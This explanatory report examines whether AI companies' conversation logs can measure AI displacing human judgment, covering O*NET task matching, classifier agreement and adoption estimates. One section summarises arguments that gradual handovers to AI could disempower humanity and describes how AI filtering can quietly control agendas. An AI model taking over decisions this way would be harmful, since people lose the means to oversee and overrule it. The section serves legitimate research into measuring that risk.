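# Can Conversation Logs Measure How AI Is Displacing Human Judgment?

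## What conversation logs contain and who publishes results from them

A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and an AI assistant wrote to each other. The companies that run the large assistants keep these logs as part of their telemetry, the usage data they collect automatically from their own products. In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, began a series of reports on the economic tasks in its logs. Microsoft (Copilot), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) have since published statistics from theirs. The statistics cover what people use an assistant for, which occupations normally do that work, and how much users delegate tasks to the AI instead of working on them with it.

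Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper in Anthropic's series, argued that such figures give policymakers lead time to respond as AI changes work. It is harder to tell whether AI is displacing human judgment, meaning that it now in effect makes decisions and evaluations that a person would otherwise have made. No log records this directly, so it has to be inferred from what the logs do contain.

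### What the record holds and what it lacks

A log consists mostly of the user's prompts and the assistant's replies. In an agent session, where the AI acts through tools such as a code editor or a web browser, the log also holds the tool calls, meaning the commands the AI issued and the results. The log includes some facts about the session as well. The documentation for OpenAI's public data series Signals lists the month, the account's plan, the country and, within the United States, the state. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic could date Claude sessions to the hour and count their turns and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes (Anthropic 2026). Logs contain little demographic information. OpenAI knows ages only from what users declare, and it guesses gender from first names, using only names that belong to one gender more than 95 percent of the time.

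The companies infer much of what they publish from the logs. They use classifiers, here language models prompted to assign a message or conversation to a category, to label whether a message concerns work, what the user wants and which occupational task is involved. OpenAI tells readers to treat these labels as "inferred behavioral categories, not self-reported attributes". Its work classifier uses the conversation up to the latest message to label whether that message is likely to be part of someone's job. The prompt gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work. A request from someone helping a friend with a complaint would probably get the same label.

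Conversation logs usually don't include the user's occupation. Handa and colleagues point out that a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from somebody planning their own meals, and the log looks much the same either way. In *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI report, however, Chin and Richmond (2026) linked more than 800,000 work messages to the job roles that senders gave when they signed up for a business account. Most messages concerned generic work such as writing emails. Of the rest, 43.5 percent concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the sender's. The sample covers eight groups of American office workers, and the figure shouldn't be generalized beyond them, but it does show how often inferring a person's job from the task would be wrong.

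Logs also don't show what happens after the conversation ends. Chin and Richmond state that they did not observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was, how much time it saved or whether a specialist reviewed it. This gap matters more for a question about judgment than the lack of occupation data does. For example, two managers might each ask for a ranked shortlist of job applicants. One might adopt the ranking unchanged, while the other disagrees with it and starts again from the applications. If neither writes another message, the logs won't show which manager accepted the ranking.

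Finally, logs do not record what the user would have done without AI, and a larger sample would not supply this information. Measuring displaced judgment requires it, because the term refers to a decision that a person would otherwise have made. Surveys can fill some of the gaps. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 survey respondents to samples of their sessions, which gave it their occupations and their views on how AI affects their work. But those answers are self-reported, and roughly 30 percent of the respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

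### The four programmes

The first paper in Anthropic's series, the Economic Index, used data only from consumer accounts. Later editions added traffic from the API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. In January 2026, Anthropic introduced five more measures for each conversation, including a rating of how much the AI decides for itself. The early reports each drew on about a week of data. The June 2026 report uses continuous sampling and covers Anthropic's agent products Cowork and Claude Code as well as chat, because, the company said, chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

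OpenAI's research began with a 2025 working paper by its economists and David Deming of Harvard. The company now updates its results in *Signals individual data* (2026), which in October 2026 covered messages through September. Microsoft's main study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), uses conversations with the free Bing Copilot. Google published last, with *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which combines data from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and the Gemini API.

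| Programme | Product | Unit counted | Sample | Dates of the data | Task scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index, first paper | Claude.ai, Free and Pro accounts | Conversation | 1 million for task matching | December 2024 to January 2025 | One O*NET task per conversation |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT research | ChatGPT, individual accounts | Message | 1.58 million in the 2025 paper; 100,000 a month in the first release of Signals | May 2024 to July 2025; Signals from July 2024 | One O*NET intermediate work activity per message |
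| Microsoft's Copilot study | Bing Copilot, United States | Conversation | About 200,000, in two sets | January to September 2024 | Every matching intermediate work activity |
| Google's ATLAS | Gemini app, AI Mode, Gemini API | Interaction, labelled by cluster | 14,653,926 | 6 to 19 April 2026 | Occupation, then O*NET task |

The unit column deserves the most attention because even the publisher can easily lose track of the unit. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the announcement of the 2025 paper, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives it as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations.

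Whether a study counts conversations or messages can change its result. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article ran to 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. Counting conversations gives the two equal weight, but counting messages gives the long exchange about 13 times the weight of the one in which the user handed the job over. Other things equal, a series built on messages will therefore show less delegation than one built on conversations, even where users behave identically.

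*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, labels each user message and then gives the whole conversation the majority label. This is reasonable for describing what a conversation is mostly about, but less useful for finding decisions, since a user may ask eight questions and leave the choice to the AI only in the ninth message. Google's system instead summarises each interaction, groups similar summaries into clusters and assigns an occupation to each cluster, so every interaction in a cluster gets the same label.

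All four programmes also leave out some usage, especially institutional use. The first Economic Index paper excludes business customers. Signals excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ATLAS contains no content from paid use of the Gemini API or from Google Workspace, the company's office software. Microsoft has since partly filled the gap with *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which applies nearly the same method to M365 Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant.

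Even when two programmes cover similar ground, their headline figures may measure different things. Google reports that in the median occupation with any AI use, AI appears in 21 percent of the tasks. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI's 43.5 percent concerns whether single messages match work from another occupation. Both figures describe breadth of use, but they cannot be compared with each other.

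Each company describes its own product from records that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data and that their published analyses often answer the labs' questions rather than the researchers'. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies, and it collected the data and gave them aggregate results.

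### O*NET, from occupation to work activity

All four programmes rely on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to connect conversations with work. Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate its several layers using economists as an example.

The O*NET database groups the tasks of each occupation into progressively broader work activities. One task it lists for economists is compiling and analysing data to explain economic phenomena and forecast market trends. The database holds 18,796 such task statements, each tied to one occupation. Every task links to one or more of over 2,000 detailed work activities, such as "Calculate financial data" and "Create marketing materials", which are general enough for different occupations to share. Each detailed activity belongs to exactly one of 332 intermediate work activities. The economists' task falls under "Analyze market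 or industry conditions", which 29 occupations perform, including marketing managers, credit analysts and political scientists. That activity belongs to "Analyzing Data or Information", one of a short list of generalized work activities.

At each higher level, labels are easier to assign but less specific to an occupation. Anthropic classifies at the lowest level, where each label is tied to an occupation. Microsoft and OpenAI classify at the intermediate level, where one label may fit dozens of occupations. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), which compares the three companies, OpenAI's 2025 paper assigned intermediate activities but reported them at the generalized level.

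Microsoft, unlike the others, labels the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If someone wants to know how to print a document, the goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train others to use equipment. A conversation may also match several user goals and several AI actions. In the workplace data from *AI in the Enterprise*, the average conversation matched 1.68 activities for the user and 3.26 for Copilot, so counting activities does not give the number of conversations either.

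O*NET doesn't cover conversations outside work, which are the majority in consumer products. Google found that over 86 percent of its conversational use was outside work and sorted that use with the categories of the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their day.

### Reliability and validity

Readers of these statistics often confuse reliability with construct validity. A measure is reliable if repeated or independent measurements give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a minute is reliable, but weight is not a valid measure of fitness, because a competitive rower and a person who never exercises can weigh exactly the same. Weighing them more often would not solve this problem.

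A classifier can also be consistent without measuring displaced judgment. OpenAI sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, and a good model may sort the same message the same way every time. One of the classifier prompt's examples of "doing" is a request to rewrite an email in a more formal tone, where the user has presumably already decided what to say. One of its examples of "asking" is what to look for in a health plan, where the answer may settle a good part of the decision. The scheme may be an excellent measure of what users request, but "doing" is not a measure of displaced judgment.

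Researchers can't observe most such concepts directly, so they look for indirect evidence. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same or a closely related concept, as a fitness score should agree with a step test. It has criterion validity if it agrees with an outside result already accepted as a benchmark, such as the time for a two-kilometre run.

Convergence is the easier of the two to obtain and, when AI does the classifying, the easier to overrate. The first Economic Index paper found that about 4 percent of occupations had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks. Iscenko and colleagues found 3 percent, using another product and a sample more than ten times as large. This agreement may reflect shared bias, since Anthropic used Claude as its classifier and Google used Gemini. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for the National Bureau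 of Economic Research, Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn that language models tend to make the same mistakes because they share training data and methods. They cite a replication of 37 annotation tasks from 21 social-science studies, in which even state-of-the-art models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of the hypotheses. Their remedy is a validation sample, a smaller set of cases that researchers also measure by an explicit and credible standard, such as human coding under a clear rubric.

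### From log to claim

All four programmes turn stored conversations into published statistics in much the same way. The company first draws a sample by choosing products, account types and dates. A language model then classifies the messages, conversations or clusters. Software adds up the labels into shares and drops groups too small to publish safely; Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this purpose. The company then publishes the totals, which OpenAI first adjusts with a little random noise to protect individual messages. Finally, someone interprets the totals, turning a share of conversations into a statement about workers or about judgment. Later steps seldom correct earlier errors. For example, a better classifier cannot restore the enterprise accounts that the sample left out. Before any of these steps, someone has to decide what the number should measure, which Dell and Rambachan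 call construct definition. The definition must be precise enough for a classifier, or a person checking its work, to apply it to an actual conversation.

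## Defining displaced judgment before counting it

The phrase "AI is displacing human judgment" is too vague for a classifier to apply because it covers at least four different changes. Suppose a clinic manager pastes a nursing job description and three applications into an assistant and asks it to rank the applicants. The assistant ranks them with a short reason for each placement, and she writes nothing more. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that HR staff increasingly use general-purpose models this way.

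### Four meanings

A person may hand the execution of a task to the AI. If the manager had told the assistant to put the applicant with the most ward experience first, she would have made the decision and the assistant would only have done the sorting. A log usually shows who produced the ranking, which is the evidence needed here.

Decisions inside the task may pass to the AI. The manager gave no criteria, so the assistant had to decide whether ward experience outweighs a specialist qualification and whether a two-year career gap matters. Evidence of this change has to show which choices were open, who made each one, and whether the manager reconsidered any. Some of those choices may be made long before the ranking. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters and found that generative AI often wrote the job descriptions, interview questions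 and scoring rubrics that recruiters later used to judge candidates. One recruitment director said that his firm does not use AI for "real decisions in hiring", although Gemini drafts its rubrics.

A person's ability or willingness to judge may weaken. After a year of asking the assistant, the manager may rank applicants less well, or stop trying. To detect this, researchers would have to test the same managers without AI at intervals and compare them with managers who never used it. Surati and colleagues report deskilling, especially among junior recruiters, but it is hard to tell from interviews whether a recruiter lost a skill or never acquired it.

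Finally, an organisation may remove the human role. The clinic, for example, could let software invite the top-ranked applicant and assign nobody to check its choice. The evidence for this would be in procedures, staffing and system permissions. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, already applies rules on automated decisions when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in a significant decision. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a business does this if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. By that test, the clinic would have replaced its manager's judgment if she approves rankings without analysing them, even though she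 is still in her post.

One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" pass along the 15 percent of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she remained responsible. Her role still exists, but the agent now makes much of the screening decision. In the strict sense, judgment is displaced only when decisions pass to an AI. People can hand over execution and still make the decisions themselves, and weakened ability is a possible later effect.

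### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides partial automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A system can automate each function to a different level. On the paper's ten-level scale for decisions, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

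A single label per conversation leaves out distinctions that the model captures. For example, the manager might have two sessions. In one, she asks the AI to rank the applicants, spends six messages adjusting the wording of an invitation, and sends it herself. In the other, she gives an AI agent her own ranking of the applicants and tells it to write and send the invitations.

| Function | Ranking session | Invitation session |
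|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Manager pastes in the applications | Manager supplies the names, agent finds the addresses |
| Analysing it | AI weighs the applications | Manager has already done this |
| Choosing | AI proposes the order | Manager has already decided |
| Acting | Manager sends the invitation | AI writes and sends the invitations |

Handa and colleagues gave each conversation one pattern of interaction and then grouped the patterns into automation and augmentation. The AI did more of the judging in the ranking session than in the invitation session, but under such a scheme the ranking session looks like collaboration because of its back-and-forth, while the invitation session looks like delegation. A single label can therefore put the two in the wrong order, and averaging over a million conversations won't correct this if the error is systematic.

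Four separate ratings would be better, but they would still mainly describe what the AI does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out a user's chosen action at level 10 and then suggests an insight at level 4. It also found that studies of level-4 systems disagree on whether domain experts show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. So the level of a suggestion is not enough to predict how much people will defer to it. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

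A newer scheme, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), starts from the user's role instead. At its lowest level, the user is an operator who controls long-term planning, and the agent makes subjective judgments, such as which data sources are more reliable, only when the user asks it to. This scheme comes closer to addressing who decides, but applying it still requires knowing what the user did, and in the clinic much of that happens after the chat.

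### Four endings to the same conversation

Suppose the assistant ranked Ana first, Ben second, and Carla third, and the manager then closed the window. She might have copied that order into the hiring system without reading the reasons. She might have already ranked the applicants herself, wanted a second opinion, and kept her own order. She might have read the reasons, concluded that the assistant overvalued a certificate, and invited Carla first. Or she might have weighed the ranking as she used to weigh advice from the ward's senior nurse, whom she no longer asks.

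The AI in effect made the decision only when the manager copied its ranking without reading it. When she used the ranking as a second opinion or overruled it, the judgment remained hers. When the ranking replaced the senior nurse's advice, the manager still decided, but the AI made an evaluation that the nurse would otherwise have made. That is also displaced judgment, but the nurse doesn't appear in the log.

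The transcript can be identical in all four cases, so even a classifier that reads text perfectly would have to give them the same label. Transcripts also seldom reveal users' values or later actions, which is why *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) mainly rated the potential for disempowerment.

Employers' records may not settle the matter either. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he puts AI summaries of interviews into the file for the hiring manager, and that people very rarely go back to the transcripts. The file looks complete whether or not anyone checked the summaries against the transcripts.

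A more direct approach is to plant errors. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, proposes sending reviewers cases they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. For the clinic, that could mean a test ranking that puts an applicant with a lapsed nursing licence first. A manager who read the applications would probably notice. One reply objects that such tests mostly catch errors testers expect. They also don't account for institutional incentives, as when a reviewer spots a problem but does nothing for fear of liability.

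### The missing comparison

Even if an analyst knew how every conversation ended, the comparison with decisions made without AI would still be missing. Take a fixed set of decisions, such as every shortlist for a nursing post in one region in one year. Displacement is then

D = H₀ − H₁

where H₀ is the share of those decisions that people would make without AI, and H₁ is the share that they make with AI available. Logs bear only on H₁, and only on the part of it that comes from users. If u is the share of decisions for which someone consults an assistant, then

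H₁ = u × H₁(users) + (1 − u) × H₁(non-users)

Suppose managers consult an assistant for 20 percent of shortlists, and the AI in effect decides half of those. People decide 95 percent of the other shortlists, and an old keyword filter settles the rest. H₁ is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.86. If, without the assistant, the filter would also have settled 5 percent of the shortlists where managers used it, H₀ is 0.95. Displacement is then 9 percentage points, far below the half that a reader might infer from the log.

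If the managers who turn to the assistant are the overworked ones, who would have left 40 percent of their shortlists to the filter without it, H₀ falls to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.88, and displacement is only 2 points. The logs are the same in both scenarios. D is also a net figure, so a manager who takes a decision back from the filter cancels out one who gives hers up. It also gives trivial and grave decisions equal weight.

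Experiments can supply the missing comparison for narrow tasks. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people picked candidates for 16 jobs, and the researchers varied the racial bias in recommendations from simulated language models. With no AI or a neutral one, participants picked equally qualified white and non-white applicants at equal rates, the University of Washington (2025) reports. When the AI was biased, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time, according to *BiasLab*. In the most extreme condition, the recommendations therefore changed at least 40 of every 100 choices, raising the favoured candidates' share from 50 to 90 percent.

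The participants still made every pick themselves. Someone who counted only who made the final selection would put H₁ at 100 percent and find no displacement. "In effect" therefore needs a rule. One workable rule is to count a decision as the AI's if the person would have followed the recommendation whichever option it favored. Researchers can test that by varying the recommendation, as this experiment did, but they can't tell from a single conversation.

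### Why measure from logs anyway

Surveys and interviews also have gaps. Surati and colleagues found 19 participants by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn, and their interviews ran over four months. Several of the recruiters they interviewed insisted that they were in control while describing habits of deference, which is a problem for any method that relies on self-reports. Handa and colleagues argue that periodic surveys cannot track use as AI capabilities change, whereas logs record behaviour as it occurs. Logs also cover far more people than interviews can.

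An indicator can be useful without fully measuring displaced judgment. One example is the share of ranking requests in which the user states no criteria. A high share wouldn't prove that managers had stopped judging, since many may apply their criteria afterwards. But if the share tripled within a year in health care and stayed flat elsewhere, a regulator would have good reason to interview clinic staff, or test whether they catch planted errors, without waiting for the next survey.

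Such an indicator needs validation. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, suggest writing down in advance how a concept should behave and discarding the candidate measures that don't behave that way. A good measure should correlate with other measures of the same concept, correlate only weakly with quantities distinct from it, and differ between groups that ought to differ. If requests without criteria indicate displaced judgment, they should be more common among managers who miss planted errors than among those who catch them, and their frequency should correlate only weakly with the length of the applications.

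Dell and Rambachan also warn that a measure can lose validity once decisions depend on it, because people adapt. If a regulator penalised requests without criteria, a software company could add a form that fills in "relevant experience" by default. The indicator would improve even though managers read no more than before. An early-warning figure is probably safest when it prompts an investigation rather than a penalty.

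### When small handovers add up

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most far-reaching reason to want such a warning. Economies, governments and cultures run on human work and decisions, which gives people influence over them. The paper argues that as AI becomes a competitive alternative for almost all of this work and decision-making, organisations will have reasons to replace people one function at a time, and that the less a system depends on people, the less able they are to keep it serving human interests. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities or on AI systems coordinating to seize power.

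*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that individually reasonable handovers of judgment to AI can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. If every clinic in a region ranks job applicants with AI, each may hire faster, but an applicant who keeps coming last may find nobody who can explain or change the ranking.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two gradual scenarios, including the one in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That paper itself holds that more automation is not enough to show disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost those means and had no realistic way of regaining them. The share of conversations in which people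 delegate decisions could rise whether or not that happens.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, gives a clearer account of what a measure would have to track. Moon and Boudreaux point out that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They base their own metrics on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. If the clinic's hiring panel had three members and any two could decide, giving one seat to an AI score would let a single person and the AI outvote the remaining member. The smallest decisive coalition would still have two members, but only one of them would have to be a person.

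The clinic could also leave all three seats to people and have an AI cut 300 applications to three before the panel meets. The coalitions would then look fully human, although the AI would have removed 297 of the options. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. If the filtering ran inside the recruitment software, the panel members' own chat logs would not record it.

To detect gradual disempowerment, a measure would have to follow the same institutions for years and include decisions that involve no chat conversation. It would have to record who can make a decision, who chooses the options and who can overrule the result. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The clinic could test this by switching the assistant off and asking its managers to rank a set of past applicants.

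## Matching conversations to occupational tasks

To claim that AI is taking over decisions in hiring or nursing, researchers have to match each conversation to the right occupation. A model first infers the task from the text. Researchers then use O*NET to find the occupation that normally performs that task, and infer that the user works in it. The second inference is weaker because the text usually reveals little about the user.

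### From conversation to task

When Handa and colleagues matched conversations to tasks, O*NET's full list of almost 20,000 tasks didn't fit into Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time, so they arranged the list as a tree. Software converted each task statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar statements into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposed broader tasks for each neighbourhood, removed duplicates and assigned every statement to the broader task that fitted best. The tree has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O*NET statements at the base.

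A smaller model first judges whether the conversation "possibly" involves an occupational task. If it does, Claude works down this tree, picking one of the 12 top-level tasks, then one of the tasks beneath it, and finally a single O*NET statement. Suppose the clinic manager asks for help rewording a rejection letter. If Claude picks the branch for creative and cultural work instead of the one for business management, it can no longer reach the statements under business management. Claude is also instructed to identify the task the assistant performed, which here was editing a letter, even though the manager was filling a post.

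In OpenAI's study by Chin and Richmond, a model reads a message along with up to nine earlier ones and picks one of O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. It then picks a detailed activity from within that intermediate activity or from the five others with the most similar titles. The second choice can therefore correct a first choice that was close but wrong, which Anthropic's tree doesn't allow.

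Unlike the other programmes, Microsoft lets a conversation match several activities. Tomlinson and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of an O*NET activity, with four rewordings of each. Software ranked all 332 intermediate activities by their similarity to these summaries, and GPT-4o then went through the full ranking in batches of 20, judging whether each activity matched. The average conversation matched about three user goals and six AI actions. The researchers divided each conversation equally among its labels, so a conversation with three user goals adds a third to each. *Where can AI be used?* incorrectly describes Microsoft as picking the one best-fitting activity.

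### How often people agree with the labels

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the assigned task acceptable in 95.3 percent of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3 percent in the middle and 86 percent at the base. The conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, who may not be typical. More importantly, the raters judged labels Claude had already chosen. O*NET lists separate tasks for diagnosing and resolving network problems and for initial debugging, and a rater might accept either for the same conversation. The 86 percent therefore doesn't measure how often a person starting from scratch would have picked the same task.

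*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that AI agents can call, included a blind check of this kind of matching. Fourteen people with graduate training in machine learning assigned a sample of the tools to O*NET tasks without seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. They agreed with the model in only 78 percent of cases even at the broadest level. At lower levels, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other less than 70 percent of the time. Tools aren't conversations, so blinding may not account for the whole gap between 78 percent and the 95.3 percent that Anthropic reported for its own top level. But a blind check of conversations would probably also come out below 95.3 percent.

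Three of Microsoft's researchers independently labelled 195 conversations and set aside 100 of them as a test. They reported their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters here because any given conversation matches very few of the activities. Suppose two people each mark 6 of 200 candidate activities as matches, and have 3 in common. They agree on 194 of the 200, or 97 percent, even though each rejects half of the other's matches. They would agree on about 94 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.48.

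Microsoft's results look similar. Agreement on individual yes-or-no answers was well over 90 percent, but kappa averaged about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between a person and the model. Tomlinson and colleagues also note that the two annotators in OpenAI's 2025 study reached a kappa of only 0.27 on a similar task. Chin and Richmond published no human check of their task labels. Microsoft's later workplace study, *AI in the Enterprise*, refers readers to the validation of the consumer version, although people may write quite differently to an assistant at work.

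These low figures are probably due more to O*NET than to the models' ability to interpret conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a model sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Compared with human labels for 194 conversations, its labels had a kappa of 0.82. Its most common error was to label a personal request as work when the user wrote in professional language. People and models mostly agree when there are three distinct categories, but two careful people often disagree when choosing among O*NET's 332 overlapping ones, so there is no agreed answer against which to judge the model.

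Adding up the labels by occupation removes some of this noise. Handa and colleagues repeated their analysis by assigning tasks to clusters of similar conversations rather than single conversations, a method close to Google's. The correlation between the two methods was as low as 0.47 for individual tasks, but at least 0.70 for occupations and at least 0.95 for broad occupational groups. This is good evidence that the results for broad groups are reliable, but weaker evidence that they are valid, because both methods used Claude and the same tree. If the tree places managers' letters under writing occupations, both methods will count them there.

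### From task to occupation

After matching a conversation to a task, Handa and colleagues credit it to the occupation that O*NET lists for that task. If O*NET lists several, they divide the count equally among them. For example, if four occupations share a task, a hundred conversations about it add 25 to each occupation's count, regardless of how many people the occupation employs.

O*NET links each task to the occupations that normally do it, but anyone can ask an assistant about that task. This is a bigger difficulty than unequal employment. Even after the screening step, 23 percent of the conversations in Anthropic's sample were not for work, and most of those still matched an occupational task. For example, someone planning a holiday itinerary added to the count for travel agents.

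Even when a conversation is known to be for work, a classifier can match it to the wrong occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that an O*NET task combines a basic activity with the purpose it serves in a particular job. For example, one of the main activities O*NET lists for economics professors is "Research topics in area of expertise". A professor who asks an assistant to help analyse data for a paper is doing that activity. But a classifier that reads only the chat will probably choose an activity about analysing data to identify trends, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. The conversation then counts towards other occupations, even though the classifier described it reasonably.

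### What a chat share can say about adoption

Even perfect labels would not make a task's share of chats an adoption rate, the share of workers doing a task who use AI for it. Bick and colleagues show why with a simple identity. Count every pairing of a worker with a task that he or she does, and call the total W. For task t, let pₜ be its prevalence, meaning its share of those pairings, aₜ its adoption rate, and nₜ the number of chats that each AI-using worker has about it. The number of chats about the task is then

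Cₜ = W × pₜ × aₜ × nₜ

Dividing by the chats about all tasks gives the task's share. W cancels out, leaving

cₜ = (pₜ × aₜ × nₜ) / Σₛ (pₛ × aₛ × nₛ)

where the sum runs over every task s. A task's chat share is therefore proportional to its prevalence times its adoption rate times its chats per use. A high share can come from any of the three.

Suppose 1,000 people debug software, 1,000 write staff appraisals, and 40 percent of each group use AI for the task. The AI users who debug have ten chats a week each, and those who write appraisals have two. Debugging then produces 4,000 chats a week and appraisals 800, so debugging accounts for 83 percent of the chats and appraisals for 17 percent, even though adoption is equal. A reader who mistook these shares for adoption rates would think AI use was five times as common in debugging.

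If a new coding agent then lets the debuggers finish with two chats instead of ten, debugging's share falls from 83 to 50 percent, even though nobody has stopped using AI. The debuggers may well be leaving more of the decisions to it than before. Of the three terms, the number of chats per task causes the most trouble for studying judgment, because people who argue with every suggestion produce more chats than people who accept the first answer.

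If every task took the same number of chats per use, task t's share of chats would be the probability that a randomly chosen AI-assisted task is task t. An analyst could then compare adoption between tasks by dividing each task's share by an estimate of how common the task is, built from employment figures and O*NET. The estimate can't come from the logs alone, because people who do the task without AI leave no chats.

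### A survey that starts from the occupation

Bick and colleagues measured prevalence and adoption directly. One of them, David Deming, also co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 paper. They used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents. Respondents typed in their job title, picked a matching occupation, and saw the ten most important detailed work activities for that occupation. They reported which of the ten they did themselves and, if they used generative AI at work, which of those they regularly used it for. The average worker did 4.7 of the ten.

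The researchers used the answers to calculate the share of AI-assisted work that each of the 332 intermediate activities accounts for, then compared these shares with those from the logs. The correlation was 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. The shares from the three companies' logs also correlated only weakly with each other, with pairwise correlations from 0.08 to 0.38.

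A few very large categories account for most of the difference between the survey and the logs. The ten largest activities make up 46 percent of use in Anthropic's data, 53 percent in OpenAI's and 61 percent in Microsoft's, but only 22 percent in the survey. A single activity accounts for between half and two thirds of the squared difference between the survey and each log. Rank correlations, which give less weight to very large categories, are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57. The logs are therefore a better guide to the order of activities than to their shares of use.

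For each source, the table gives the largest activity, its percentage of AI use, and the percentage of American workers whose occupation includes that activity in O*NET.

| Work activity | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Design computer systems and software | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
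| Gather information on paper or online | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 | 6.6 |
| Direct an organisation's operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 43.0 |

The number of chats per use can't plausibly explain the first row, because editing would need at least 100 times as many messages per use as the average task. Bick and colleagues' explanation is that far more than 2.4 percent of workers edit text, but O*NET treats their editing as part of other tasks, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A classifier without the user's occupation puts all of this editing in the editing category. It needn't move a large share of each other task's messages there to inflate the category. If 2 percent of messages truly belonged under editing, and the classifier also put 13 percent of the rest there, the category would reach about 15 percent.

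The last row matters most for displaced judgment, because directing an organisation's operations consists largely of making decisions. It is the largest AI-assisted activity in the survey, and about a third of the people who do it use AI for it, but it is almost absent from the logs. Some of that use must be classified there as editing, analysis or gathering information. Anyone who looked under this heading for AI use in managerial decisions would find almost nothing and might wrongly conclude that there was none.

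### What merging categories repairs

If classifiers mostly confuse neighbouring activities, merging them should make the sources agree more closely. Bick and colleagues recalculated the correlations after combining the 332 activities into 37 groups and then into nine.

| Sources compared | 332 activities | 37 activities | 9 activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
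| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

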